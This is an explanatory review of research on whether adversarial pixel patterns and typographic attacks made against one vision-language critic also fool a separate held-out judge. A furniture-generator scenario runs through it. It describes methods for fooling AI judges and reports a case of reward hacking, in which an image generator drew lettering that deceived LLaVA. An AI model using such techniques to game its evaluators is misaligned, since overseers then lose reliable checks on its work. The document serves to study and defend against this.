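A judge can also be a model from outside the CLIP family. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) describes how three such models differ in training. ALBEF first aligns the embeddings of pictures and texts, as CLIP does, and then fuses them with another network that attends to both. TCL also compares pictures with pictures and texts with texts. BLIP combines three training tasks.

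In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how well attacks transfer among ALBEF, TCL, a transformer CLIP and a convolutional CLIP, using one source model at a time and a budget of 8/255. Among pictures for which the tested model had ranked a correct caption first, they counted how often it no longer did so after the attack. The table compares a standard pixel attack with their own method on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs.

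| Source | Tested model | Standard pixel attack | New attack, which also changes one word of the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer CLIP | Convolutional CLIP | 13.5% | 83.0% |
| Convolutional CLIP | Transformer CLIP | 5.7% | 70.9% |
| Transformer CLIP | ALBEF | 3.3% | 61.5% |
| Transformer CLIP | TCL | 4.8% | 65.0% |
| ALBEF | Transformer CLIP | 11.0% | 70.1% |
| ALBEF | TCL | 24.5% | 97.7% |

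The standard attack's results support Fu and colleagues' account, in which most exploits made for one model fail on another. The asymmetry between the two kinds of CLIP encoder appears again in both columns. Transfer is also higher between ALBEF and TCL than between either of them and CLIP. ALBEF and TCL both mix image and text more closely than CLIP does.

The last column overstates the danger to a judge, because the attack changes the caption as well as the picture. Yu and colleagues also test an older method that changes only a word in the caption. Captions altered to fool the transformer CLIP caused failures in 28.8% of cases on that model and 30.6% on the convolutional one. It's hard to call this a transferred exploit, because a caption with a wrong word fits the picture less well. The company writes its own prompts and the generator can't edit them, so J would face only the pixel changes.

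With one source and a fixed budget, transfer still ranges from almost none to very high, depending on the method. An exploit developed against a single critic may therefore fool other models too. Yu and colleagues' retrieval tests also leave out BLIP, so they don't show whether ImageReward, which is built on BLIP, would catch an exploit of a CLIP critic.

PickScore and HPSv2 are a different case because both began as CLIP models. *Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest measurement. It tests DenseCLIP, a model fine-tuned from CLIP to find and label objects in a picture. With pixel changes limited to 8/255, pictures altered to fool CLIP lowered DenseCLIP's detection score from 24.0 to 20.3, a drop of about 15%. Pictures altered to fool DenseCLIP lowered CLIP's success at finding the right caption by 9.0%. Each attack wiped out nearly all the performance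 of the model it was designed to fool, so starting from the same encoder did not by itself make the attacks transfer strongly.

This is only weak reassurance about preference models. DenseCLIP has extra parts for locating objects and does a different job from CLIP, whereas PickScore, like CLIP, compares an image embedding with a text embedding. Liu and colleagues also used a standard attack for these figures, of a kind that Yu and colleagues found transfers badly even between two plain CLIP models.

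Liu and colleagues then optimized pictures against CLIP and DenseCLIP together. The pictures eliminated DenseCLIP's performance but barely affected CLIP's. The paper gives CLIP's drop as 15.7% in one place and 0.0% in another, so the exact number is doubtful, but both are small. They attribute the difference to the two models' gradients pointing in different directions, with DenseCLIP's dominating. A developer who adds up several critics' scores could likewise end up training mostly on one of them.

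### Encoders trained to resist small changes

The company might choose a judge hardened against pixel attacks. TeCoA and FARE train CLIP further on altered pictures so that the alterations have less effect. Huang and colleagues tested one encoder trained with each method, both hardened against changes of up to 2/255.

The universal patterns at 12/255 reduced the TeCoA encoder's accuracy by 6.6% and the FARE encoder's by 13.4%, far less than for the ordinary encoders. Both were less protected against the two other kinds of change. An attack that limited the overall size of the change but let individual pixels vary more reduced accuracy by 27.0% for TeCoA and 58.3% for FARE. A visible patch reduced it by 95.8% for TeCoA and 96.2% for FARE, about the same as the 96.0% drop for ordinary encoders with a patch made with 64 sources.

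A generator can add a patterned cushion, a window or a vase. These objects are more like a patch than a faint change across the whole picture, so training on faint changes may not cover the exploits a generator would find.

Hardening also lowers the encoder's accuracy on unaltered images. In Fu and colleagues' tests, TeCoA training at 1/255 lowered ViT-B/32's average accuracy on these images from 59.9% to 47.0%, and training at 8/255 lowered it to 30.1%. Their own method, which uses an ordinary ViT-B/16 as a teacher, lowered it only to 57.8%. Under attack at 1/255, their method's accuracy was 35.2%, compared with 27.0% for TeCoA, but a stronger attack reduced their method's accuracy to 11.4%.

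### One critic or an ensemble

Training against several critics should produce exploits that transfer better to other models, and simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose an odd texture in the wood raises one critic's score by 0.04 and leaves the others unchanged, while warm window light raises every critic's score by 0.02. A generator trained on the first critic gains more from the texture. If the developer averages four critics, the texture adds only 0.01 and the light still adds 0.02, so training now favours the light. The texture probably wouldn't raise a held-out judge's score, but the light may well raise it.

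The pixel studies are fairly encouraging for a generator trained on a single critic. Many of the exploits should be specific to that critic. When they are, J's score will stay flat or fall while C's keeps rising. Yu and colleagues' results with one source show that this is only a tendency.

When a generator is trained on an ensemble, a rise in J is weaker evidence of real improvement, because any remaining gaming is more likely to affect J too. The four critics that Eyring and colleagues combined fall somewhere between one source and 16, and their variety is limited because three of them derive from CLIP. A J from the same family would be a poor test. A better J would differ from every critic in training data and method, and be good at the task.

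Fu and colleagues combined ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 into one system. Under attack at 1/255, the pair kept 18.1% accuracy, against 17.4% for ViT-B/32 alone. They don't say how they attacked the pair, but the figure makes sense if the attack used both models' gradients. ViT-B/16 keeps most of its accuracy on pictures made to fool only ViT-B/32. If this carries over to generators, the company gains more by keeping a good second model out of training and using it as the judge than by adding it to the training score as another critic.

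## Why pixel attacks reach some text-generating models and not others

Evidence is mixed on whether pixel patterns that mislead CLIP models also mislead text-generating VLMs, even though many of these VLMs use a CLIP encoder to process pictures. Some patterns badly damage the captions of models that weren't used to make them, but images optimized to force one particular response rarely work on a second model. If the furniture company trains its generator on a CLIP score and uses a VLM to check the chairs, it needs to know which of these results applies.

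### Fragile features that many models share

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of why attacks transfer between models. Training pushes a classifier to use anything in a picture that predicts the label. Some of these features are obvious to people, such as a cat's ears. Others are faint pixel patterns that a tiny change can reverse. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same fragile features, so a change that reverses those features misleads all of them.

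To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures until a network assigned them to a different class, relabelled each picture with that class, and trained a new network on these pictures. Nearly every label looked wrong to a person. Yet the new network classified ordinary pictures correctly much more often than chance, so the faint changes must have carried real information about the classes.

This explains why pixel changes transfer at all. It's less helpful for explaining failures such as the weak transfer from CLIP to ALIGN, since both models learned from captioned web images.

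### Two networks that agree on every picture

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation that covers failures too. They distinguish changes to a network's input from changes to its internal representation, the list of numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. Their proof starts with a network that scores a picture x by

f(x) = w · φ(x)

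where φ(x) is the representation, a list of H numbers, and w is a list of weights. They then construct a copy that stores the same information in a different form:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹ φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀ w

Q can be any invertible matrix, but the easiest case to picture is a rotation. The change to the weights cancels the change to the representation, so the copy gives every picture the same score as the original:

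w̃ · φ̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

Suppose two judges each store two numbers for a chair, one for wood grain and one for upholstery, and both use the grain number as their score. The original judge stores grain first, as (0.3, 0.5), and the copy stores it second, as (0.5, 0.3), so both score the chair 0.3. Sharpening the grain in the picture raises the grain number in both judges, and both scores rise by the same amount. But if someone adds 0.1 directly to the first number stored in each judge, the original's score rises to 0.4 while the copy's stays at 0.3, because the copy's first number is for upholstery.

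The general case works the same way. Any change to the pixels affects both networks equally, because they compute the same function. Adding the same list of numbers δ to both representations raises the original's score by w · δ and the copy's by w · (Qδ). For a change of a given size, the original's score rises most when δ points in the same direction as w. The copy's gain divided by the original's gain is then

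R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. In high dimensions, a random rotation almost always turns w to nearly a right angle from where it started. R therefore averages 0 and is negative half the time, and its average size, ignoring the sign, is about √(2/(πH)). For H = 768, that is about 0.03. If an internal change raised C's score by 0.06, the same change would typically move J's score by about 0.002, and would lower it as often as it raised it.

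Gupta and colleagues describe this average effect as falling exponentially with H, but by their own formula it falls with the square root of H. It takes four times as many dimensions to halve it. What does fall exponentially is their upper limit on the chance of a large effect:

P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

With 768 dimensions, the chance that R is at least 0.1 in either direction is at most about 4%, and the chance that it is at least 0.2 is less than one in two million.

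The proof gives a better explanation of why internal changes fail to transfer than of why pixel changes succeed. It assumes that the two networks give every picture the same score, which already implies that pixel changes transfer perfectly. If C and J did score every picture the same, J would be useless as a check. Real networks mostly agree on ordinary pictures but can disagree on altered ones, as Fu and colleagues found with CLIP models. We still need something like the shared features described by Ilyas and colleagues to explain why separately trained networks would respond alike to an altered picture.

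### Ten classifiers and thirteen language models

Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction on ten ResNet18 networks, which are small convolutional classifiers. They trained all ten on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, changing only the random seed. They then optimized a single pattern on one, three, five or seven of the networks to make them classify 20 pictures from one class as another chosen class. They added the pattern either to the pixels or to the representation at one of four layers.

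The pixel patterns worked about as well on the other networks as on the source networks, or slightly less well. The patterns added to representations fooled the source networks but mostly failed on the others. Those added at the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations are still fairly similar there.

Gupta and colleagues' pixel patterns transferred far better than those in Katzir and Elovici's tests of networks with different seeds, perhaps because the changes were larger. Gupta and colleagues used perturbation budgets from 0.25 to 1.0. If those are fractions of the full pixel range, even the smallest is about 64/255.

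Adding source networks did not seem to improve transfer in this test, although it made a large difference in the CLIP experiments. A likely reason is that the extra ResNets were near-copies of those already in use, while the larger CLIP pools added new designs and training data. If this is right, a developer who trains on several critics of the same kind gets few of the benefits or drawbacks of an ensemble.

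A change made inside one model should also work in another that stores information in the same way, and Gupta and colleagues tested this with language models. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets, saving it at intervals to get 13 versions, including the original. They then changed one version's behaviour by optimizing a set of vectors that is fed directly into the model ahead of the text. These vectors often worked equally well on the other versions, but the same kind of attack nearly always failed to transfer between independently developed language models.

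The models' representations are consistent with this result. For the same text, the average cosine between the representations of two fine-tuned versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Gupta and colleagues also measured CKA, which compares the overall structure of two sets of representations and is unaffected by rotation. It was as high as 0.99 for some pairs of independent models. Like the networks in the proof, these pairs have much the same structure but different orientations.

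Preference models fine-tuned from the same CLIP model may also stay aligned in this way. But the weak transfer between CLIP and DenseCLIP suggests that alignment may not be enough for a pixel attack to transfer.

Separate development may also offer less protection in the future. Gupta and colleagues cite research suggesting that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow. If that continues, even internal changes might start to transfer between models from different developers.

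### Does a picture act like an internal change?

In a common type of text-generating VLM, a small network called a projector converts the vision encoder's embeddings of a picture into vectors that the language model can use. Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the true input to such a system, and that a picture acts more like a change to the language model's internal representations. If they are right, attacks through the picture should rarely transfer.

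Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 text-generating models and found little transfer of images optimized to force particular behaviour. Text attacks transferred better, but not reliably. Gupta and colleagues optimized a string of text on two VLMs at a time and tested it on 14 others. It worked on some of them as often as on the source models, but a single string's success rate could range from 0% on one model to 100% on another.

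They also compared how different VLMs represent the same 100 pictures. Immediately after the projector, no two models had similar representations, but by the last layer, models that shared a language model did. Changes that the researchers optimized in the projector's output vectors transferred to other models. Since the language models respond to the same vectors in similar ways, the encoder and projector seem to prevent pixel attacks from transferring between some models.

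However, a picture is still an input to the system as a whole. The proof adds the same δ to both representations, and a pixel change doesn't do that. Each model computes its own internal change from the altered picture. If Ẽ is the target model's encoder and P̃ its projector, the change that reaches its language model is

P̃(Ẽ(x′)) − P̃(Ẽ(x))

If a pattern makes most vision encoders treat a picture of a chair as a picture of a shark, VLMs built on those encoders should describe a shark, even if they store "shark" in completely different ways. This is because each projector has learned to convert its own encoder's output for its own language model. A pattern that relies on the quirks of one projector to produce an exact sentence can't transfer to another model this way. A picture may therefore behave like an input or like an internal change, depending on which part of the system the attack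 exploits.

### Captions from models the attack had never used

Huang and colleagues optimized universal patterns only on CLIP-type encoders, then added them to the images given to four text-generating models. None of these models used any of the source encoders as its vision encoder. The table gives the relative drop in performance for patterns made with one source encoder and with 64.

| Model | Captions (MSCOCO), 1 source | Captions (MSCOCO), 64 sources | Answers (VizWiz), 1 source | Answers (VizWiz), 64 sources |
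|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 18.9% | 64.1% | 46.1% | 67.3% |
| OpenFlamingo-3B | 34.1% | 53.3% | 26.5% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-7B | 9.4% | 29.6% | 25.7% | 40.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 12.3% | 28.6% | 5.7% | 4.0% |

MSCOCO is a collection of captioned photographs, and VizWiz contains questions blind people asked about photographs they took. The caption scores measure how closely the wording matches captions written by people, so a drop of 29.6% doesn't mean 29.6% of the captions were wrong.

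The patterns affected VLMs whose projectors and language models had no role in making them, which counts against the idea that changes to a picture rarely transfer between VLMs. Using more source encoders also strengthened the attack in most cases. For LLaVA's captions, the drop was about three times as large with 64 source encoders as with one.

MiniGPT-4 had an unusually small relative drop on VizWiz, 4.0%, but its drop on MSCOCO captions was almost the same as LLaVA's. VizWiz isn't generally harder to attack, since BLIP-2 had its largest drop there. MiniGPT-4 may have answered the VizWiz questions badly even before the attack, leaving little performance to lose, and the relative drop alone doesn't show whether a model is robust or poor.

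MiniGPT-4's result is also hard to explain by the vision encoder alone. It uses the same vision encoder as BLIP-2 with a different language model, yet BLIP-2's caption scores fell more than twice as much. The scoring may again be partly responsible, because MiniGPT-4 tends to write long descriptions, which don't match short human captions well even when they are accurate.

### What a shared vision encoder contributes

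Mittal and colleagues measured transfer between VLMs more directly. They optimized altered pictures on one complete VLM, with a budget of 16/255, and tested them on another. A second version of the attack also targeted features inside the vision encoder. The table shows how often the altered pictures spoiled the tested model's output, averaged over captioning, classification and two kinds of question.

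| Source | Tested model | Attack on the model's output | Attack on the output and the vision encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | 50.7% | 68.5% |
| BLIP-2 | LLaVA | 30.4% | 53.3% |
| BLIP-2 | OpenFlamingo | 14.4% | 23.4% |
| InstructBLIP | BLIP-2 | 22.9% | 49.0% |
| OpenFlamingo | BLIP-2 | 3.4% | 10.1% |
| OpenFlamingo | LLaVA | 3.7% | 10.3% |

BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP have the same vision encoder but different language models, and attacks transferred better from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP than for any other pair. Attacks that also targeted the vision encoder transferred better for every pair that Mittal and colleagues tested. Both findings fit the idea that pixel attacks transfer between VLMs mainly through what their encoders have in common.

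Still, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder. InstructBLIP was developed from BLIP-2, so the two models also connect the encoder to the language model in the same way. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA both use a CLIP ViT-L encoder but connect it differently, and pictures made on OpenFlamingo rarely worked on LLaVA. The source model also matters. With the stronger version of the attack, pictures made on BLIP-2 affected LLaVA about five times as often as pictures made on OpenFlamingo did.

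All of these figures are untargeted rates. Mittal and colleagues reported their cross-model results this way because they thought it unwise to compare targeted rates across such different designs. They observed that targeted transfer was also notably higher between models with similar vision encoders, such as BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and varied widely between other models.

One proposed explanation is that the models use the picture differently. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP combine picture and text early, so the picture should influence the whole answer. In LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, on this account, the picture's influence fades as the answer gets longer. That would make a long answer harder to control through the picture than a very short one, such as a grade.

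For the furniture company, a VLM judge that shares the training critic's encoder is riskier than one with a different encoder. But a different encoder doesn't guarantee a low transfer rate.

### Spoiling an answer, dictating one and raising a score

The two results probably differ largely because Huang and colleagues' patterns in the table above only had to spoil an answer, while the images in the study of more than 40 models had to produce a particular kind of response.

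The difference between spoiling and dictating can't be the whole explanation, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Huang and colleagues optimized their patterns on up to 64 encoders, with no projector or language model. The other study optimized images on complete VLMs, and combining eight of them still produced little or no transfer. Nobody has compared spoiling with dictating while keeping the source models, budget and optimization method the same.

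In one example, Huang and colleagues show VLMs responding to a picture in line with the description that a targeted pattern was optimized for. The example doesn't give a success rate, but it suggests that an attack can do more than spoil an answer. It can transfer the gist of the target description, even if it can't dictate the exact words.

Raising a judge's score seems closest to this middle case. The attack has to make the VLM rate the chair a bit more highly, which takes more than confusing it but doesn't require any particular wording.

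A small shift in probability may be enough if the company averages over the judge's possible grades. Suppose a VLM has a 70% chance of giving a chair 6 out of 10 and a 30% chance of giving it 7. Its average grade is 6.3. If a change to the picture moves ten percentage points from 6 to 7, the average rises to 6.4, although 6 is still the most likely answer. An experiment that counts only changed answers would miss this.

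Optimizing against a CLIP critic pulls the picture's embedding towards the prompt, much as Huang and colleagues' targeted patterns pull it towards a description. The resulting picture is likely to affect a VLM judge with a similar encoder if the company asks how well the picture fits the prompt. A question about whether all four legs reach the floor should be safer, because the prompt doesn't mention legs and optimizing the critic's score does little to push the generator towards a false impression of them. These predictions follow from how the attacks work, but none of these experiments tested them.

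### Closed models in 2026

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, tested recent closed models on a task much like a judge's. They altered captioned photographs from Flickr30K to fool ALBEF, then asked other models whether each caption matched its picture. GPT-5.4 labeled 56.4% of 1,000 altered pairs "mismatch", and GPT-5.5 labeled 45.2% that way. The tested versions of these OpenAI models date from March and April 2026.

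Ren and colleagues count all these answers as successful attacks. But like Yu and colleagues, they replaced a word in each caption as well as changing the pixels (here by up to 2/255), so "mismatch" was sometimes the right answer. The models had instructions to overlook small differences, which makes it more likely that many of the reported mismatches were real.

In Ren and colleagues' tests on smaller models, replacing a word caused more failures than changing pixels. With ALBEF as the source and a transformer CLIP as the target, a standard pixel attack caused 8.3% of correct caption matches to fail, replacing a word caused 29.2% to fail, and the full method, which does both, caused 52.5% to fail. Larger pixel changes also increased failures. When they kept the word replacement and raised the pixel budget from 1/255 to 16/255, the failure rate rose from 47.6% to 72.2%.

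There is also no figure for how often the closed models answer "mismatch" for unaltered image-caption pairs. This matters because LLaVA-Mistral-7B, an open model, answered "mismatch" for 90% to 94% of pairs under all four attacks compared, even though those attacks differed greatly in strength on other models. It may give that answer to most pairs, altered or not.

These experiments also push the judge towards failing a picture rather than passing it. To test whether a closed judge can be gamed, researchers would need to start with pictures it correctly rejects, optimize only the pixels against a CLIP critic, and count how many it then accepts.

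## Written words in the image

Written words can mislead a vision-language model without any optimization. In a typographic attack, someone puts a word in a picture, and the model reports what the word says instead of what the picture shows. This doesn't depend on a source model, so it may work on any model that has learned to read. Adversarial pixel patterns are computed on particular source models, which is partly why so many of them fail on other models.

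### The apple labelled "iPod"

Goh, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) first reported the effect in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a study of what individual units in one of OpenAI's CLIP models respond to. Some units respond to an idea in whatever form it appears. One responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so the model classified a poodle covered in dollar signs as a piggy bank. It also classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note on it as an iPod. For a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written over it eight times, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

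According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI attributed the weakness to training on pictures and text together. Web captions often repeat words visible in the picture. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) calls these parrot captions, and its examples include a graphic about "7 habits for swim parents". If the caption repeats the printed words, CLIP can pick it out of the training batch by matching the words alone, because the other captions probably don't mention swim parents. It can do this without learning what swimming or parents look like.

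*Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (Wang, Zhao and Larson, 2025) cites a finding that half the images in LAION-2B, a public dataset used to train many CLIP models, contain text.

This suggests that written words should transfer better than pixel noise, which relies on the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. The word "armchair" means the same in any font or handwriting, and training on captions that repeat the words in an image favours reading them, whatever the network's random seed or architecture.

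### 1,162 sticky notes

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 111 models. Nine people used their own phones to photograph everyday objects, indoors and outdoors, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten English word, such as "taxi" beside a clock. The 1,162 photographs show 660 kinds of object and 206 different words.

Each photograph has two edited copies. For the clean copy, the team painted over the note in its own colour to remove the word. For the synthetic copy, they typed the word back on in a standard computer font, matching the original ink. The rest is identical in all three versions, so any difference in accuracy must come from the word or its lettering.

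Of the 111 models, 99 have separate image and text encoders, like CLIP and SigLIP. They chose between the object's name and the written word by cosine similarity. The other 12 are text-generating VLMs, which got the same two options as a multiple-choice question. With only two options, every wrong answer is the written word, so the error rates are targeted rates, apart from the few mistakes that models also made on the clean copies.

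The 99 encoder models usually scored above 97% on the clean copies. Handwritten words lowered their accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and typed words by 36.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic attacks are a good substitute for real ones. Their average counts support this for the encoder models that did well on clean copies. The handwritten and typed versions had the same outcome for 85% of photographs, and 95% of the handwritten words that fooled a model also fooled it in type. The two versions agreed less for text-generating VLMs. Handwriting fooled them on 28% of photographs and type on 26%, but only 62% of the successful handwritten words also worked in type. An image generator's lettering is probably closer to the typed version, though generators can misspell. Accuracy also fell as the note took up more of the picture, and a generator can produce letters of any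 size.

### Why some encoders resist the word

OpenAI's nine CLIP models did worst, with accuracy between 32.0% and 60.8% when the handwritten notes were present. The model that Goh and colleagues had studied fell from 98.2% to 32.9%. Eleven SigLIP models trained on WebLI scored between 81.0% and 89.7%.

Training data explains part of this. Westerhoff and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 encoders trained on different selections from CommonPool, a large collection of image-text pairs from the web. The encoder trained on the unfiltered pool scored 88.7% with the notes visible. Two filters that kept pairs related to ImageNet's categories raised the score to 91.0% and 91.8%. The score fell to 71.2% with a filter that kept the pairs rated highest by OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

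Filtering by CLIP scores seems to have passed the weakness on to later models. A CLIP model probably gives high scores to pictures that have their own captions written on them, so the filter leaves more of these parrot captions in the next model's training data. The LAION and DataComp datasets were also filtered by CLIP scores. A judge that another group trained from scratch on one of these datasets may therefore have inherited the weakness indirectly from OpenAI's model, which would make it less independent of a CLIP critic than it appears.

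More training also makes the problem worse. In the full results, a ViT-B/32 that saw about 128 million training examples scored 89.8% on the clean copies and 90.6% with the notes visible, so the notes did not lower its accuracy. A ViT-B/32 trained on about a hundred times as many examples scored 98.9% on the clean copies and 79.3% with the notes visible. The weaker model had probably not learned to read. Choosing a judge that can't read isn't much of a solution, because it will also be worse at recognising objects.

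The evidence on architecture is weaker. Westerhoff and colleagues report that OpenAI's transformers resisted written words better than its ResNets, averaging 43.6% accuracy against 35.8%. Most of that gap comes from one transformer, ViT-B/32, and without it the transformers average 37.9%. Models with smaller patches were generally less accurate, perhaps because smaller patches capture letters in finer detail. The number of parameters made no noticeable difference among the encoder models.

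### How often one word could fool both models

These accuracies don't show whether the same photographs fooled two models, which is what matters for a held-out judge. They do limit the possible overlap, because every model saw the same photographs. Let e_C be the share of photographs the critic gets wrong and e_J the share the judge gets wrong. The transfer rate, which is the share of the critic's errors that the judge also makes, must satisfy

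max(0, e_C + e_J − 1) / e_C ≤ transfer rate ≤ min(1, e_J / e_C)

Suppose the furniture company's critic is OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which chose the written word for 59.9% of the photographs. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for nine possible judges.

| Judge | Accuracy, word covered | Accuracy, word visible | Possible transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, RN50x4 | 98.2% | 32.9% | 45–100% |
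| LLaVA-Llama3, 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% | 34–100% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 13–80% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% | 0–63% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 0–31% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 0–25% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 0–20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 0–15% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 0–5% |

The true rates are probably in the upper part of each range, because large notes tend to fool many models. The choice of judge still matters a lot, since a second OpenAI CLIP model would repeat at least 45% of the critic's errors and GPT-4o would repeat at most 5%.

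The four LLaVA models all use the same OpenAI encoder, which scored only 33.9% by itself. Paired with different language models, it scored between 39.5% and 84.9%. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a larger language model can make up for a vulnerable encoder. That is true of the largest LLaVA, but accuracy did not always rise with size. The 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA 1.6 scored almost the same, the 12B Gemma did worse than the 4B one, and a 90B Llama model did worse than the 34B LLaVA.

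Replacing LLaVA's encoder with a more robust one didn't help in a small test. Westerhoff and colleagues used an encoder that lost only 25 points to the notes when tested alone, compared with 65 for OpenAI's. The LLaVA they built with it lost 44 points, and the original lost 42. They used a single small language model and didn't tune the training, so a better result may be possible. Still, a company can't assume that a VLM is as robust as its encoder.

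Wang and colleagues tested transfer more directly. They used a CLIP model to find words whose embeddings were close to each picture's, wrote those words on the pictures, and asked InstructBLIP to choose between the true label and the written one. Random words lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy from 62% to 49%. Words selected with CLIP lowered it from 63% to 39%, so CLIP's embeddings helped find words that misled the other model. This is an easy case for transfer, because InstructBLIP has a similar encoder and its training data overlaps with CLIP's. InstructBLIP also got more than a third of the pictures wrong before any words were added.

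The most useful words for a generator to write in an image are those of the prompt. An image of a faulty armchair is already close to the prompt "a comfortable wooden armchair" in CLIP's embedding space, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this closeness would make the written words more effective.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2024 and 2025, so their figures may not hold for 2026 models. Research on typographic attacks continued in 2026. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* and *QuISE* proposed new defences that year, and *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* extended the attacks to models that handle sound as well as pictures.

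### Does the encoder still see the object?

In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) attribute CLIP's errors to the captions it has to choose from, not to its encoder, which they argue records both the object and the written word. They printed a wrong label on 500 ImageNet pictures and first gave CLIP two captions, such as "an image of a cat" and "an image of a dog". Adding two longer captions that also mentioned the printed word, such as "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on it", raised accuracy by 30% for a smaller CLIP model and 58% for a larger one.

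The result makes sense if the image embedding contains some "cat" and some "dog". With two captions, the one that matches the object competes with the one that matches the word. The longer caption matches both, so it can score highest even if CLIP doesn't ignore the word.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, trace the cause to the encoder. A vision transformer has one vector for each patch of the picture and an extra summary vector, which becomes the embedding that CLIP compares with captions. Components called attention heads copy information from the patches into the summary vector. Hufe and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the printed label off the summary vector at each layer. The classifiers' accuracy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% at the end, while information about the object built up gradually.

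To find the heads responsible, they pasted words along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there:

score of a head = Σ over pictures of (attention to patches with text) / (attention to all patches)

A few heads scored far above the rest. Starting with the highest-scoring head, the researchers switched off the heads' contributions to the summary one at a time, keeping each one off if accuracy on pictures with misleading words improved. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures could fall by a full percentage point. In the smallest model, they switched off 8 of 144 heads.

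Hufe and colleagues also checked that these heads cause the errors. The printed word had less influence on CLIP's answer when they reduced the heads' attention to the patches, and more when they increased it.

With the heads turned off, a large CLIP model (ViT-G) improved from 46.7% to 68.8% on ImageNet pictures with wrong labels printed on them, still below the 83.2% it scored on the same kind of pictures without the labels. Turning heads off also made the models worse at reading. Another model, ViT-L, went from recognising 66% of printed words in a reading test to 36%. That makes it a poor judge for posters or shop signs, but this may not matter to a furniture company.

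The two accounts differ more on where the fault lies than on what happens. Particular heads can add the word to an embedding that also contains the object. The LLaVA results fit this too, since a language model couldn't name the right object if the encoder had discarded it. However, LLaVA receives the patch vectors, while a CLIP score depends only on the summary vector. Hufe and colleagues point out that their repair might do little for LLaVA, because text can still reach the language model through the patches.

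### Telling a judge to ignore text

A CLIP judge takes no instructions and just compares the picture with a caption, such as "a comfortable wooden armchair". If those words are carved into the backrest of a broken chair, they can raise the score whether or not the encoder also detects the chair. The company could add a rival caption, such as "a broken chair with the words 'comfortable wooden armchair' on it", and reject drawings that match it better than the original. Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggests that this might work, but they didn't test it on scores.

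Warning a text-generating VLM about misleading text in an image may not protect it. When Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their question, the models remained about as vulnerable as before.

In Cheng and colleagues' tests, misleading words lowered LLaVA's accuracy by about 42 percentage points, averaged over four kinds of question. Telling it to focus on colours, shapes and composition reduced the loss to 31.6 points, while making it describe the picture in detail before answering reduced the loss to 19.7. A second round of description brought it to 18.2. Combining these prompts with an instruction to ignore the typography reduced the loss further. The description probably helps because it puts facts about the object into words, which the language model can then use alongside the printed label.

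Westerhoff and colleagues told their models to reply with a single letter, so the models had no chance to describe the image after being warned. A company that wants a grade from a VLM should therefore ask it to describe the chair before giving a number. Besides causing misreadings, text overlays can raise the grades VLMs give.

### A generator that wrote the number

Black and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, found that this exploit can arise without an attacker. They rewarded an image generator for showing the requested number of animals, as judged by LLaVA. The generator learned to draw lettering that loosely resembled the number's name instead of drawing the right number of animals, and LLaVA accepted it.

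Reinforcement learning can gradually teach a generator to write words in its pictures. Some of a generator's pictures contain stray marks that look a bit like letters. If a few of these marks resemble "six" and LLaVA answers "six", those pictures earn a higher reward, and the next update makes such marks more common. Drawing exactly six animals is hard for many generators, so rough lettering may have been an easier way to raise the score. In a comparison with a similar method, Black and colleagues trained without the usual KL penalty. If the counting run also lacked it, nothing in the reward kept the generator close to its starting point.

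A second VLM might well have made the same mistake. Cheng and colleagues printed wrong numbers on 5,000 pictures and asked two models to count the objects. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 62.1%, and InstructBLIP's from 85.6% to 39.3%. On a smaller set of counting questions, LLaVA still lost about 20 points after two rounds of description.

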